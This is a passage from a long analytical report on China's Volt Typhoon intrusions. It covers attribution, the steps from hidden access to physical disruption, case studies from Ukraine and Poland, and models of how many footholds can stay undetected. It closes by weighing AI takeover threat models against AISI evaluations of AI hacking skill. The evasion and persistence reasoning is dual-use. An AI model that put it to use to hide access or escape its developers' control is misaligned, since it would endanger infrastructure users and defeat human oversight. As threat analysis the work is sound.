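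CVERC's use of sources is another reason for doubt. Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024) found that two of the three companies cited in the July report had complained that it misrepresented their research. *China's Influence Ops*, by the American security company SentinelOne, argues that the October report had political aims, including drawing attention away from Chinese spying in Europe and stirring up debate over Section 702, the American law behind much of the surveillance that CVERC criticises.

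CVERC objects that Washington and Microsoft have not produced enough evidence to link Volt Typhoon to China. Even if its reports have political aims, the objection has some basis, because outsiders can't check everything behind the American attribution. But the reports offer no better explanation of the intrusions.

### The Geneva meeting

A Chinese official may have come closer to an admission in private. The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) describes a meeting between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in December 2024. According to a former US official, the Americans said that China didn't seem to understand how dangerous pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure was, or how much the United States would view it as an act of war. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese foreign ministry, then indicated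 that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan.

Neither Wang nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible. The former official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The two sides largely set Salt Typhoon aside to focus on Volt Typhoon, which the Americans considered an unacceptable provocation.

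Some later coverage lost this ambiguity. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) is more careful in its text than in its headline. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) is a better title. Taiwan News and CPO Magazine's *WSJ* also carried the story. All of them relayed the Journal's article, so the claim still depends on one newspaper and its unnamed sources.

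China disputes the story. Its embassy in Washington didn't answer the Journal's specific questions about the meeting, but accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander China". A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes a headline from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in which the foreign ministry calls the report a "distortion of facts".

Even if the Journal's account is accurate, it is better evidence of who was responsible than of what they planned to do. Taiwan could be a reason for China to spy on American ports as well as to sabotage them. Wang is a diplomat and may not know what military hackers are doing. The Americans themselves wanted to convey doubt that China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, were fully aware of the hacking.

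Dakota Cary, a China expert at SentinelOne, told the Journal that an official would probably acknowledge the intrusions only on instructions from the top of Xi's government. In his view, China wanted Washington to know that it had the capability and was willing to use it. If the remarks were meant to frighten Washington, though, China had reason to exaggerate what its hackers could do.

### Could the access itself have been a warning?

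The American officials concluded that the hacking was meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan, SecurityWeek reports. If so, the footholds could achieve their purpose without anyone using them, because a president who expected power and water outages at home might hesitate to send the navy.

For the footholds to work as a warning, Washington would have to know about them. Lonergan and Poznansky point out that an American version of the idea, sometimes called "mutually assured disruption", would require Washington to credibly signal to Beijing in advance what it could disrupt, which is notoriously hard in cyberspace. China would face the same problem. If a Chinese official named fifty water companies to prove that China had access to their systems, the companies would immediately start removing the intruders.

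Volt Typhoon also spent years avoiding discovery. That makes little sense if the main purpose from the start was to frighten Washington, unless China planned to reveal the access in a crisis. It would then have needed working footholds, and its preparations would have looked the same as preparations for sabotage.

The warning more likely came later. By December 2024, the US government had been publicizing Volt Typhoon for a year and a half. Wang could allude to the intrusions without revealing any foothold, because American officials had already announced them and called them alarming. The group's continued secrecy also fits this explanation, since a state that wants to deter an opponent benefits if the opponent knows that the state has access, but not where.

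Deterrence could also backfire. Lonergan and Poznansky point out that disrupting daily life in America might rally the public behind a strong response instead of keeping the country out of the war, and that fear of this might restrain China. They are less hopeful that China would spare infrastructure the US military needs. If China had already decided to fight and expected American forces to come, it would have little reason to hold back anything that could slow them down, and surprise would help it do that more than a warning would.

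### Access held by other states

China isn't the only state that keeps access of this kind. In 2018, the US government accused Russia of penetrating American organisations in energy, nuclear power, water, aviation and other sectors. Lonergan and Poznansky wrote in February 2025 that Russia didn't appear to have used that access for an attack, even though many people feared it would when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Martin adds that Russia made no serious attempt to use cyber disruption to deter Western countries from supporting Ukraine.

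The United States has reportedly done similar things. In 2016, The New York Times described Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if the dispute over its nuclear programme led to war. In 2019, the paper reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid. President Trump denied the report, but National Security Council officials told the paper they had no security concerns about the report's details. The paper took this as a possible hint that Washington wanted Moscow to notice. If so, the story helped solve the signalling problem, as American publicity about Volt Typhoon later did for China.

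CVERC, citing leaked NSA documents, accuses the NSA of planting more than 50,000 pieces of spyware around the world and intercepting network equipment on its way to customers to install backdoors. It says the NSA's own word for this was "pre-position". Even if all of that is true, it doesn't show that China's hackers were doing anything different.

These cases make the American reading of Volt Typhoon more plausible, because they suggest that major powers do prepare in this way. They also show that a state can hold such access for years without attacking. Martin notes that China has no history of disruptive cyberattacks and that, according to the US government, there was no sign that it intended to use Volt Typhoon's access. This is weak evidence of what China would do in a war with the United States, since there hasn't been one.

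### How well the word "pre-positioning" fits

Volt Typhoon's hidden access is well established. The evidence that the group meant to use it for disruption is strongest at the victims where the hackers looked for a way into operational technology (OT), tried passwords on OT equipment or copied switchgear diagrams. At those sites, preparation for sabotage is clearly a better explanation than espionage alone. At a university or a defence contractor, espionage is the simpler explanation unless investigators find more specific evidence of planned sabotage.

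The hackers' superiors may not have chosen between espionage and sabotage. Access to a port's systems can supply intelligence regularly and still be available for sabotage in a war, so they could have postponed the decision or left it to someone else. "Pre-positioning" accurately describes a campaign that deliberately kept the option of sabotage open, but it doesn't imply that China had decided to attack.

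Most of what investigators have described publicly is stolen passwords and knowledge of networks. Someone would still have had to log in and do the damage. Martin writes of "digital booby traps", and Mike Waltz, shortly before becoming Trump's national security adviser, spoke of "cyber time bombs", but the public evidence doesn't imply that anything was waiting to go off.

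## Could the hidden access have been turned into physical damage?

Volt Typhoon's hidden access could probably have been used to cause physical damage at a few sites, though the damage might not have lasted long. No public report shows the group using its access to interrupt a service, and Fortune (2024) wrote nine months after the campaign became public that it "still hasn't played its hand". Outsiders can only judge indirectly how ready the group was to cause damage, from how close it got to the equipment and from what happened in Ukraine and Poland, where other hackers did use hidden access.

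### The steps between a foothold and a stopped pump

Suppose an intruder has just entered a water company's office network and wants to be able to stop the pumps on a day of their choosing. They need five things, which form a rough ladder from access to effect:

1. Access to the IT network, such as a working VPN account.
2. Credentials valid in OT, meaning usernames and passwords that the pump-control computers also accept.
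3. Presence on a control system, such as the computer from which operators start and stop the pumps.
4. Knowledge of the process, including which pumps matter, what the alarms mean and how the staff would respond.
5. A tested means of disruption, so that the intruder has good reason to expect the plan to work on this plant's equipment.

Intruders don't always take these steps in order. They can learn about the process from plans on an office file server before they touch a control system. A vandal could also skip the last two steps and start switching things off, but the result would be hard to predict and the operators might undo it within minutes.

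Specialists use a similar model called the ICS (industrial control system) Cyber Kill Chain, which Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee published in 2015. Its first stage ends when an intruder has broken into a control system, and its second ends when an attack affects the plant's operations. Assante and Lee applied it in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report for SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which uses the model's stages to classify hacking groups.

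### How high Volt Typhoon climbed

For most known victims, the public evidence shows access only to the IT network. But some companies let the same accounts work on office and OT computers, and CISA's advisory says that in certain cases the group could have logged in to OT systems with passwords from the stolen account databases. It lists possible consequences, such as interference with server room cooling or with energy and water controls, and says the group could sometimes have reached the security cameras at infrastructure sites. The advisory doesn't report that the group did any of this.

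The advisory's most detailed case is a water utility. Over nine months, the intruders moved to a file server, the domain controller, a server for managing databases and another for managing virtual machines. The virtual-machine server was next to the utility's OT, and CISA thinks the group probably chose it for that reason. There the intruders looked through a remote-login program's saved connections. CISA says the group "potentially had access" to connections for water treatment plants, wells, an electrical substation and network security devices.

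The nine months refer to the group's movement between servers, not to time inside the pump controls. The advisory doesn't report anyone opening any of the saved connections, though CISA believes they would have let the group in. If CISA is right, the utility belongs on the second step of the ladder, with the third within reach.

The substation also fits Littleton, which supplies both electricity and water, though a large water company may have its own substation. If the utility is Littleton, the passage doesn't necessarily contradict its manager's statement that he wouldn't call anything related to the substation compromised, because the intruders may have had a way into the substation that they never used.

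Only one confirmed case clearly reaches the third step. In that case, the hackers moved into one control system and could have moved into a second. CISA describes it in a single sentence, without specifying the sector, what the system controlled, or whether the hackers could have given it commands. CISA also doesn't connect this case to the water utility, so the two together don't show that hackers spent nine months working their way into the pumps.

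### What Dragos reported for 2025

Dragos (2026) described more advanced activity by the group it tracks as Voltzite. The hackers got into US oil and gas pipeline operations through cellular gateways, which connect remote equipment over the mobile network. From there they reached engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to configure and program the controllers. They copied configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which operating conditions would shut the process down. Dragos therefore moved the group into the second stage of the kill chain.

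The Record reports that the group stole sensor and operational data during 2025. Dragos also linked Voltzite and its supplier Sylvanite to the exploitation of Cityworks, a program that utilities and local governments use to map and manage their equipment. The maps could help an attacker decide which sites to target.

On the ladder, the pipeline intrusions combine presence on a control system with growing knowledge of the process. The intruders entered the second stage of the kill chain, but the intrusions don't show that they completed it or had a tested means of disruption.

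Dragos says several groups are mapping control loops. In a water tower's control loop, a sensor measures the water level, and a controller compares it with a target and starts or stops a pump. An intruder inside that loop could in principle falsify the reading or change the command. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* explains that attackers who have mapped a loop no longer need to guess how the process behaves.

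But the phrase covers different activities. Dragos says Kamacite mapped loops across US infrastructure from March to July 2025 by scanning devices visible from the internet. Kamacite supports the hackers Dragos blames for attacks on Ukraine's grid. Voltzite's work on engineering workstations went deeper, but Dragos doesn't report that Voltzite changed how any process ran.

The interest in shutdowns looks like preparation for causing one. It could also be caution, since an intruder who wants to stay hidden needs to know what would shut down the plant to avoid doing so by accident. Both explanations could apply to a group that wants to wait for years before acting.

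Dragos doesn't name the victims, so outsiders can't check these findings with them. The company also sells OT security, and its announcement of the findings ends with the claim that its own technology is "the most effective" available. Still, the account is probably right in outline, because it is specific and describes a further step in the movement towards OT that CISA had already documented from its own work with victims. It deserves less confidence than CISA's findings, and a few pipeline companies are too little evidence for conclusions about the whole campaign.

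Part of the disagreement about how far hackers get may also come from different labels for the same machines. Engineering workstations often run Windows, and Dragos complains that companies hit by ransomware therefore record them as IT and report that their OT was unaffected. An official who says no intrusion affected control systems and an analyst who found an intruder on an engineering workstation could be describing similar events.

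Nobody has published evidence that Volt Typhoon had tested a way to disrupt a particular American plant. Breached.company, a blog, describes leaked documents about a Chinese training platform called Expedition Cloud, where operatives supposedly practise attacks on replicas of foreign power grids and transport networks. A blog is weak support for such a strong claim, and even if the documents are genuine, a training platform doesn't show that anyone had a working plan for a specific utility.

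### Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The attacks on the three companies started within 30 minutes of one another. The US government later attributed them to Russian state hackers.

SANS and E-ISAC think the companies' weak defences would have let the intruders study the networks from inside for six months or more, though this figure is not a measurement of how long they were there. They rate this long reconnaissance and the ability to coordinate several attacks at once above any of the attackers' tools.

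Investigators found malware at all three companies, but SANS and E-ISAC conclude that it couldn't have caused the outages by itself. The attackers caused them remotely, using stolen logins and the companies' own software. A group like Volt Typhoon, which lives off the land and rarely uses malware, may therefore still be able to cause a blackout in the same way if it has reached the control system and understands it.

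The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. They wiped computers, disabled communications equipment at substations and flooded one company's call centre with calls so that customers couldn't get through. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours.

Recovery of the control systems took much longer. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reported in February 2016 that all three companies were still running under constrained operations. The alert relies mainly on interviews with staff at the affected organisations, because the American team couldn't independently review the technical evidence. The length of the blackout doesn't reflect these two months of constrained operations, during which another attack might have been harder to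 handle.

In December 2016, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for a little over an hour, until staff restored it manually. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes both outages to the same group, which it calls Electrum.

### Kyivstar in 2023

A cyberattack on 12 December 2023 cut off service for many of the roughly 24 million subscribers of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters the following month that the hackers had been inside Kyivstar's systems since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Kyivstar restored service in stages over about a week.

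This was the longest service interruption among these cases, and the attackers didn't need to reach any pumps or breakers. A phone company delivers its service largely through its servers, so an intruder who controls them has fewer steps left before they can disrupt it. Volt Typhoon's footholds in telecoms companies may therefore have been closer to usable than its footholds in water companies, where the pumps can often keep running after the office computers fail.

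### Poland in 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large plant that produces heat and electricity. CERT Polska (2026), the national computer emergency response team, revealed in August 2026 that they had also hit a second, smaller plant that day.

The earliest clear trace of the attackers at the wind and solar farms dates from 8 December, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. They erased many of the records, so they may have entered earlier. They damaged control equipment, and the regional grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculates that the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

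The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Its records show suspicious activity from March 2025, and the intruders behaved a lot like Volt Typhoon. They worked mostly in office hours, were particularly interested in industrial control systems, stole the account database in July and then went quiet. CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same hackers carried out the attack in December, but it considers the pattern consistent with a single actor.

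On 29 December, the attackers tried to wipe data throughout the plant's internal network. Security software detected changes to its decoy files and stopped the wiping on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again that day with a slightly different version of the wiper, which also failed. If they were the same people who had entered in March, they gained very little from nine months of access.

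The attackers did more to the physical process at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to one of the wind farms. From there the attackers crossed the regional grid operator's private mobile network and found a poorly protected controller at the plant. They began exploring on 18 December, and on 29 December they stopped a steam turbine and its water treatment system.

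At about 7.30 that morning, while the attackers were still in the network, the operators began recovery work. They reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The plant's managers didn't suspect an attack. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they told CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others that day, but its investigation took more than three months, partly because the reset had deleted the controllers' logs. An attacker can therefore stop a plant's equipment without revealing the foothold, at least if the incident looks isolated.

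CERT Polska and Dragos point to different groups. CERT Polska found that the attackers' relay equipment largely matched that of a group known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly, whereas Dragos blames Electrum. Western governments link both groups to Russia's security services.

| Case | Time inside beforehand | Effect | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Possibly six months or more | About 225,000 customers without power | Several hours | Manual operation; control systems constrained two months later |
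| Kyiv, December 2016 | Unclear | Power cut in part of the city | Just over an hour | Manual operation |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | At least seven months | Loss of mobile service across Ukraine | Days | Services restored in stages |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | At least three weeks at one site | Loss of remote contact and control | Generation never stopped | Farms kept running locally |
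| Large Polish plant, December 2025 | Possibly nine months | Attempt to wipe data | Mostly blocked | Security software stopped the wiping |
| Smaller Polish plant, December 2025 | Eleven days | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Short outage | Controllers reset and reloaded from backups |

How long intruders have been in a network is a poor guide to how much damage they can do. The hackers stopped a turbine at the smaller plant after eleven days because they had found a direct route to the controllers. At the larger plant, they failed to wipe even the office computers, though they may have had access for nine months. Because the route to the controllers matters so much, a five-year foothold in an American utility's office network isn't necessarily more dangerous than a two-week-old one.

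### Why access decays

Password resets, new firewalls and staff turnover can cut off an undetected intruder. CISA found that Volt Typhoon returned to the same organisations, often over several years, to "continuously validate and potentially enhance" its access.

How fast intruders lose access isn't known. If routine changes cut off 3% of untouched footholds each month, to use an invented figure, an intruder who started with 100 would have about 69 after a year and 16 after five years. To keep 100 working, the intruder would have to check them all every month and replace about three.

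Knowledge of the process also goes out of date, often less noticeably. An intruder whose password has expired gets an error message, but if the water company installs a larger pump, the configuration file stolen last year still opens and describes the old one. Even recent knowledge can have gaps. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers had been exploring the network only days earlier, yet they failed to connect to some of the motor controls, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance.

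A tested means of disruption is probably the hardest thing for an intruder to keep current. Practising stopping the pumps at a working plant risks alerting the operators. The intruder could test the plan on a replica instead, but would have to go back for new files to update it whenever the plant changed.

Access to OT equipment may last longer than access to an office account. Companies often keep controllers in service for many years, and much of the equipment the hackers damaged in Poland still had its default password. An intruder who found such a device might be able to return to it years later. But the owner could still cut off the route to it by changing a firewall, without touching the device.

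Software can do some of the work of maintaining access. On the day of the Polish attacks, the same hackers also hit a manufacturing company. They had set up its firewall to retrieve a privileged user's password every week and send it to them, so changing the password wouldn't lock them out for long. But the scheduled tasks that did this were visible in the firewall's control panel, and each transmission was another chance for somebody to notice.

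### Hours, days or lasting destruction

In the Ukrainian and Polish cases, hidden access led to interruptions lasting hours or days. SANS and E-ISAC rate the 2015 blackout's effect on the whole power system as low, because it was short and reached only a small share of Ukraine's electricity customers. They think it was probably a high or critical event for the three companies attacked.

Some equipment was beyond repair. The attackers in 2015 permanently disabled communications devices at substations, and the controller through which attackers entered the smaller Polish plant would no longer start. Companies can replace these devices fairly easily. Replacing a large power transformer can take more than a year, but the attackers didn't destroy any transformers in these cases.

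Hackers can destroy large machines. In the 2007 Aurora experiment, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator with a simulated cyberattack (Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security, 2016). Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Its makers designed it for one type of installation and reportedly tested it on similar centrifuges first, so they had completed every step needed to turn access into physical damage. No public finding shows that Volt Typhoon has done so at any American site.

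Interrupting operations requires much less than causing physical damage. Dragos reports that ransomware gangs, which have little need to understand the industrial process, are causing outages of several days at industrial companies. Volt Typhoon could plausibly have done something similar wherever it controlled a victim's accounts, and could perhaps have shut down the physical process at the few sites where it reached control systems. The length of each outage would have depended partly on whether the victim had working backups and could run its equipment by hand.

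These recoveries all happened when only a few organisations needed help. The Ukrainian companies had staff who could operate substations manually, and the smaller Polish plant had operators on site who reacted within about half an hour. A small utility with one IT worker might take much longer. If hundreds of utilities failed on the same day, they would also compete for the same outside specialists and spare parts, so an outage that one company could end in hours might last for days or weeks.

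## Can many footholds stay secret at the same time?

Whether an intruder can keep hundreds of footholds secret depends partly on whether "secret" refers to each foothold or to the whole campaign. A foothold stops being secret when anyone but the intruder learns that it exists, but the campaign stays secret until somebody finds a foothold and recognises it as part of a larger operation. If a technician at a water company notices a strange login, blames a former employee and resets the password, the intruder loses that foothold but the campaign is still secret. A campaign can also be widely reported while most of its footholds are still hidden.

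### A simple model

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the risk of discovery adds up. Suppose each foothold has probability s of staying hidden for five years, discoveries are independent, and a discovery is equally likely at any time. One foothold then stays hidden for T years with probability s^(T/5). These probabilities multiply, so n footholds all stay hidden for T years with probability s^(nT/5).

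If s is 0.5, a single foothold has a 76% chance of staying secret for two years. Ten footholds have about a 6% chance of all staying secret that long, and fifty have about one chance in a million. For a given s, the chance depends only on the product of n and T, so hiding fifty footholds for two years is as hard as hiding one for a hundred years. With fifty, there is an even chance that at least one is discovered within about five weeks.

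To have a 90% chance of keeping all fifty footholds hidden for two years, the intruder would need to keep the yearly risk of discovery to about 0.1% or less per foothold. When s is 0.5, the yearly risk is about 13%, more than a hundred times that limit.

But the intruder may not need all fifty footholds to stay secret. On average, it would lose 12 in two years and keep 38. If thirty were enough for its plan, it would have a better than 99% chance of still having at least that many, provided nobody used the early discoveries to find the rest. On the same assumptions, somebody will almost certainly find a foothold, but most of them will almost certainly survive. A lot therefore depends on whether the first finder uses that discovery to help find the others.

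### Published estimates that could replace the invented ones

There seems to be no published estimate of s for footholds in utilities. The closest substitute comes from research on zero-days, which are also secrets that an attacker wants to keep for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, studied exploits (pieces of attack code) from a group of developers whose identity was kept confidential. Of the 127 exploits whose lifetimes could be estimated, half lasted at least 5.07 years before an outsider publicly disclosed the flaw, which is almost exactly s = 0.5.

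Their 95% confidence interval for that median is 3.71 to 7.55 years. Across this range, ten footholds would have a 2% to 16% chance of all lasting two years. For fifty, the chance would be between one in 130 million and one in 10,000.

The match with s = 0.5 is a coincidence, and the comparison is rough. Researchers anywhere can study a popular program for flaws, but few people ever look inside one water company's network. However, the company's staff use that network every day and might notice something odd.

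The zero-day data also cast some doubt on the assumption that discovery is equally likely at any time. Ablon and Bogart judged a constant risk a reasonable fit, but outsiders had found a quarter of the exploits within about 18 months. With a constant risk and the same median, that would have taken about 25 months. If footholds behave similarly, one that has lasted three years is safer than a new one, and an intruder who keeps replacing lost footholds faces the higher early risk each time.

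Other estimates differ widely. When Ablon and Bogart instead counted how much of the stockpile outsiders discovered each year, the median was only about 5.7%. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, by contrast, a man named Brown from Exodus, a company that deals in zero-days, put the average shelf life at "closer to 1 year". The model turns these differences into enormous ones:

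| Basis for the risk | Yearly risk per foothold | Ten all hidden for two years | Fifty all hidden for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, s = 0.5 | 13% | 6% | One in a million |
| Yearly count in Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 31% | 0.3% |
| One-year average life, in Motherboard | 63% | Two in a billion | Practically zero |
| Needed for a 90% chance with fifty | 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

There is also some evidence on how long whole campaigns last. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,509 reports on covert hacking operations, typically by states, from 2014 to 2023. Of the 235 campaigns with precise enough dates to measure, half lasted 137 days or less. The longest lasted 1,766 days, slightly less than the five years for which Volt Typhoon kept some of its access.

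That makes Volt Typhoon look exceptional, but the dates run from the first known activity to the last, so they don't directly measure how long a campaign stayed secret. Some short campaigns may have ended because the hackers had got what they wanted, and undiscovered campaigns can't be dated at all.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models human conspiracies in much the same way, assuming that a leak from any one member exposes the whole secret. Grimes estimated the yearly risk of a leak per person from three exposed cases, including the US government's PRISM surveillance programme, and used the lowest estimate, about four in a million. Even at that rate, a conspiracy could have at most about 2,500 members to keep its risk of exposure over five years below 5%. Grimes acknowledges that the estimated risk may be too high because it comes from conspiracies that were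 exposed.

His rates are of little use for footholds because he considers only leaks by insiders, and a water company is an outsider with every reason to end the secret. His formula doesn't work for larger risks either, because it treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the expected number of leaks. That number can then never exceed one a year, however many people are involved. This makes little difference when the risks are tiny. But for fifty footholds with a 13% yearly risk each, his formula would give about a 14% chance that all of them stay secret for two years, instead of one in a million.

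### When one discovery leads to others

Real footholds often share methods or equipment, so discoveries aren't independent. In the extreme case, all fifty leave the same trace, and anyone who learns to recognise it can find them all. With s at 0.5, the intruder then has a 76% chance of keeping all fifty for two years and a 24% chance of losing them all. The average loss is still 12 footholds.

If the intruder's plan needs all fifty footholds, shared methods raise its chance of success from one in a million to 76%. If the plan needs only thirty, they lower that chance from over 99% to 76%. The same arithmetic applies to an intruder who reaches fifty companies through one provider's management system.

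Volt Typhoon seems to have moved away from shared equipment. Lumen linked the KV botnet to the group's attacks on telecoms, government and green energy, so identifying the botnet's relays gave investigators a lead in several sectors. Help Net Security reports that with Silent Train, the operators restored the early relays to their original state after a single session, so a victim who traced one connection would have learned little about the next victim. But Lumen could still look for the chains everywhere by using the recurring network pattern McLaughlin describes.

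### Networks that nobody watches

The model gives every foothold the same risk of discovery, but some owners have almost no chance of noticing an intruder. Fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring, according to an estimate in Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026).

That estimate is uncertain, and the company's other figures are higher. The page for its annual report, Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026), says that 30% of OT networks "have visibility", which may be a looser standard. The announcement of that report, Dragos' *Launched* (2026), says that 46% of the company's assessments found adequate monitoring, so more than half did not. The 46% is likely too high for OT networks in general, because organisations that ask for an assessment probably care more about security than most.

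Suppose 45 of the fifty footholds are in networks where nobody could ever discover them, and the other five have the usual s of 0.5. The chance that all fifty stay hidden for two years rises from one in a million to 25%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the few well-monitored victims. The intruder could reduce that risk by avoiding those victims, but they include some of the largest electricity companies.

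Outsiders may still find a foothold that the network's owner has missed, as the FBI did at Littleton. The Dragos estimates also cover only OT networks, while most of Volt Typhoon's known footholds were in office networks. Monitoring may be poor there too. CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026) reports that under 5% of the environments Dragos assessed kept the logs needed to detect the group's techniques.

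### Discoveries that nobody recognises

An owner can also find an intruder, or signs of one, without exposing the campaign. In 30% of the incidents Dragos investigated in 2025, the investigation began because somebody noticed that something seemed wrong, not because of an alert. In many of those cases, nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an intruder was responsible. Dragos also found that 82% of organisations had no clear rule for when odd behaviour in their equipment should lead to a security investigation.

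Suppose only one discovery in ten leads anyone to recognise the campaign, and the intruder replaces each foothold it loses. With fifty footholds and s = 0.5, the campaign has a 25% chance of staying secret for two years. If nine in ten of the networks are also unwatched, the chance rises to 87%.

With these two guesses, neither of them absurd, success goes from a one-in-a-million chance to a likely outcome. So we can't use the model to predict whether a campaign of fifty footholds would stay secret. But it does show that the number of footholds can matter less than how many are in well-watched networks and how often defenders compare findings.

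Timing also changes the result, because an intruder acquires footholds gradually. The *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) points out that when numbers change, the risk has to be added up over time. An intruder that adds footholds at a steady rate and reaches fifty after two years has had 25 on average. In the original model, the chance of no discovery by then is about one in a thousand. If the intruder then waits two more years for a crisis, the chance of no discovery over all four years falls to about one in a billion.

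### How Volt Typhoon's secrecy ended

The first known discovery of the campaign was at the port in Houston, 21 months before the campaign became public. The group had failed to keep every foothold hidden, as the simple model would predict for any large campaign. The public learned of it so much later largely because investigators needed time to work out what they had found.

Some footholds stayed secret after the campaign became public. The hackers were in Littleton's network for almost six months after the public warnings of May 2023 before the FBI called. Rob Lee predicted in The Record that nobody will ever find some of the others.

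Other groups have kept operating after being discovered. QTFY broke into three national laboratories about five years after the FBI began investigating it. CSO Online reports that Azurite, a group that overlaps with Flax Typhoon, continued despite public exposure, sanctions and the loss of infrastructure.

Exposure still seriously hurts an intruder that depends on surprise, because once utilities know about the campaign, they can practise running their equipment by hand, and governments can plan for several failures at once. An intruder that doesn't need surprise, only enough working footholds, can continue, though it will probably lose footholds faster and have to replace more.

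## How much does a state's campaign show about what an AI could do?

Volt Typhoon bears on AI takeover mainly through an argument from precedent:

1. A state group held hidden access to infrastructure in several sectors for years.
2. A capable AI could do what that group did.
3. Scenarios in which an AI holds such access therefore start from a realistic premise.

The first step is sound, within limits. Nobody has shown that Volt Typhoon held hundreds of footholds at once, or that it could have caused physical damage through more than a few, so a scenario in which an AI does either needs other evidence.

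The second step mixes up skill and circumstances. An AI might be able to move through a water company's network as well as a Chinese operator does, but the operator also has an employer who pays for the work, protects those who do it and wants it to succeed. A state using AI for its hacking would provide the same support, while an AI acting against its developers' wishes, as in the takeover scenarios, would have to manage without it.

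Unpatched firewalls and missing logs would help any intruder, including an AI, as much as they helped Volt Typhoon. The campaign is therefore good evidence that an intruder can stay hidden in such networks for years, but weaker evidence about which intruders could do so.

### Skill

AI models have become good at attacking networks very quickly. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2026, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By May, a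 newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

These tests didn't measure whether the model could stay hidden. AISI gave it access to the network at the start, used no active defenders and didn't penalise it for actions that would have set off alarms. The network also had only about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

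The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, the earlier version had got stuck in the IT part of that network. The newer result is some evidence that an AI could get from a foothold to the control system, which few of Volt Typhoon's known intrusions did. But an AI attacking a real plant would have to learn about that plant's particular equipment and operators.

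AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company's network and has no planted way in. The goal is to obtain the hash of an administrator's password, which is similar to Volt Typhoon's theft of account databases. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the test in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

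Zero Energy had automated security software, but still no people or AI systems responding to alerts. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, and a router error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results weren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That is less reassuring for a water company with one IT worker and no security team. Haigh also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves.

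Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models, measured evasion separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI that gets better at breaking in will also get better at staying hidden, which is the more important skill for a campaign like Volt Typhoon's.

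AI models can also find zero-days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's model discovered and used two during an evaluation on browser software. Volt Typhoon exploited flaws in firewalls and management systems, so the result doesn't transfer directly. Still, an AI might not have to depend on flaws that others have published.

### What Chinese hackers already do with AI

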